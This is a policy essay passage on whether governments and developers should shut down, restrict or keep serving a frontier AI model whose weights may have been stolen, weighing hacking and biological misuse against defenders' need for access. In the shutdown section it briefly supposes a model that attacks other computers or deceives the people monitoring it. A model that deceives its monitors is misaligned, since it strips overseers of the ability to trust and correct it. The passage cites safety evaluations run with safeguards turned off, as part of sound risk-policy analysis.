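A copy becomes obsolete when a freely downloadable model does the same things as well or more cheaply. Destroying the copy then makes almost no difference, since its holder can download a replacement. But an obsolete copy can still be harmful, depending on whether the task it helps with gets harder.

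In hacking, targets get harder as defenders repair their software. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards turned off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Someone who stole GPT-5.6 Sol would probably struggle against a network like that, but could still attack a clinic that hadn't updated its software for two years.

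A model that gives a novice enough help to make a known pathogen in 2026 will probably still give enough help in 2036. Newer models don't make the pathogen harder to make, although screening orders for synthetic DNA and other defences could. How much a stolen copy adds to the danger depends on what other developers publish. If they all removed the relevant knowledge from their open-weight models, the stolen copy could remain unusually dangerous for years and would be worth continuing to look for. They may not all be that careful. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it tested for comparison.

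### Choosing between shutdown, restriction and continued access

A full shutdown is easiest to justify when there are no outside copies, as with a newly released hosted model whose weights are still secure. O is then zero and defenders have no copies to defend against, so the only comparison is between the harm the service does and what its customers would lose.

Shutdown is also the best choice when the hosted model is itself dangerous. If a model attacks other computers or deceives the people monitoring it, giving it to hospitals and power companies for their defence would put it inside the systems they most need to protect, so they would be better off with an older model.

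Targeted restriction suits a model that is very good at hacking and has already been stolen. The thief can still use it, and many of the flaws it can find are probably still unfixed. The developer should block the dangerous functions for the public and quickly approve access for organisations that maintain important software or run essential services. An order like the one of June 2026 would not interrupt defenders' access if it included from the start the exceptions that the Commerce Department added two weeks later.

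If a model can help design a biological weapon, its hosted service probably helps defenders less in the short term, because biological defences are slow to build. That makes d small and favours cutting off the dangerous ability at once, even if a thief still has a copy of the model. It may be enough to disable the model's help with biology for everyone except vetted laboratories. If the developer can't do this reliably, it should shut down the service.

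Officials will often have to act before they know which of these cases they face. Unless the model itself may be out of control, a reasonable first step is to suspend public access briefly while keeping access open to defenders the developer has already vetted. The suspension should end if investigators find no serious danger, or if the harm comes almost entirely from outside copies.

Keeping a model available to everyone makes the most sense once similar models are free to download. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight models had nearly reached that point for hacking by June. The claim was somewhat premature, since Mythos Preview was still well ahead of them, but the argument gets stronger as a given model ages. If the government shut down a year-old hosted model that had several open-weight equals, attackers would switch to one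 of those in an afternoon. Defenders could switch too, but a hospital that had built its security tools around the old model might need months.
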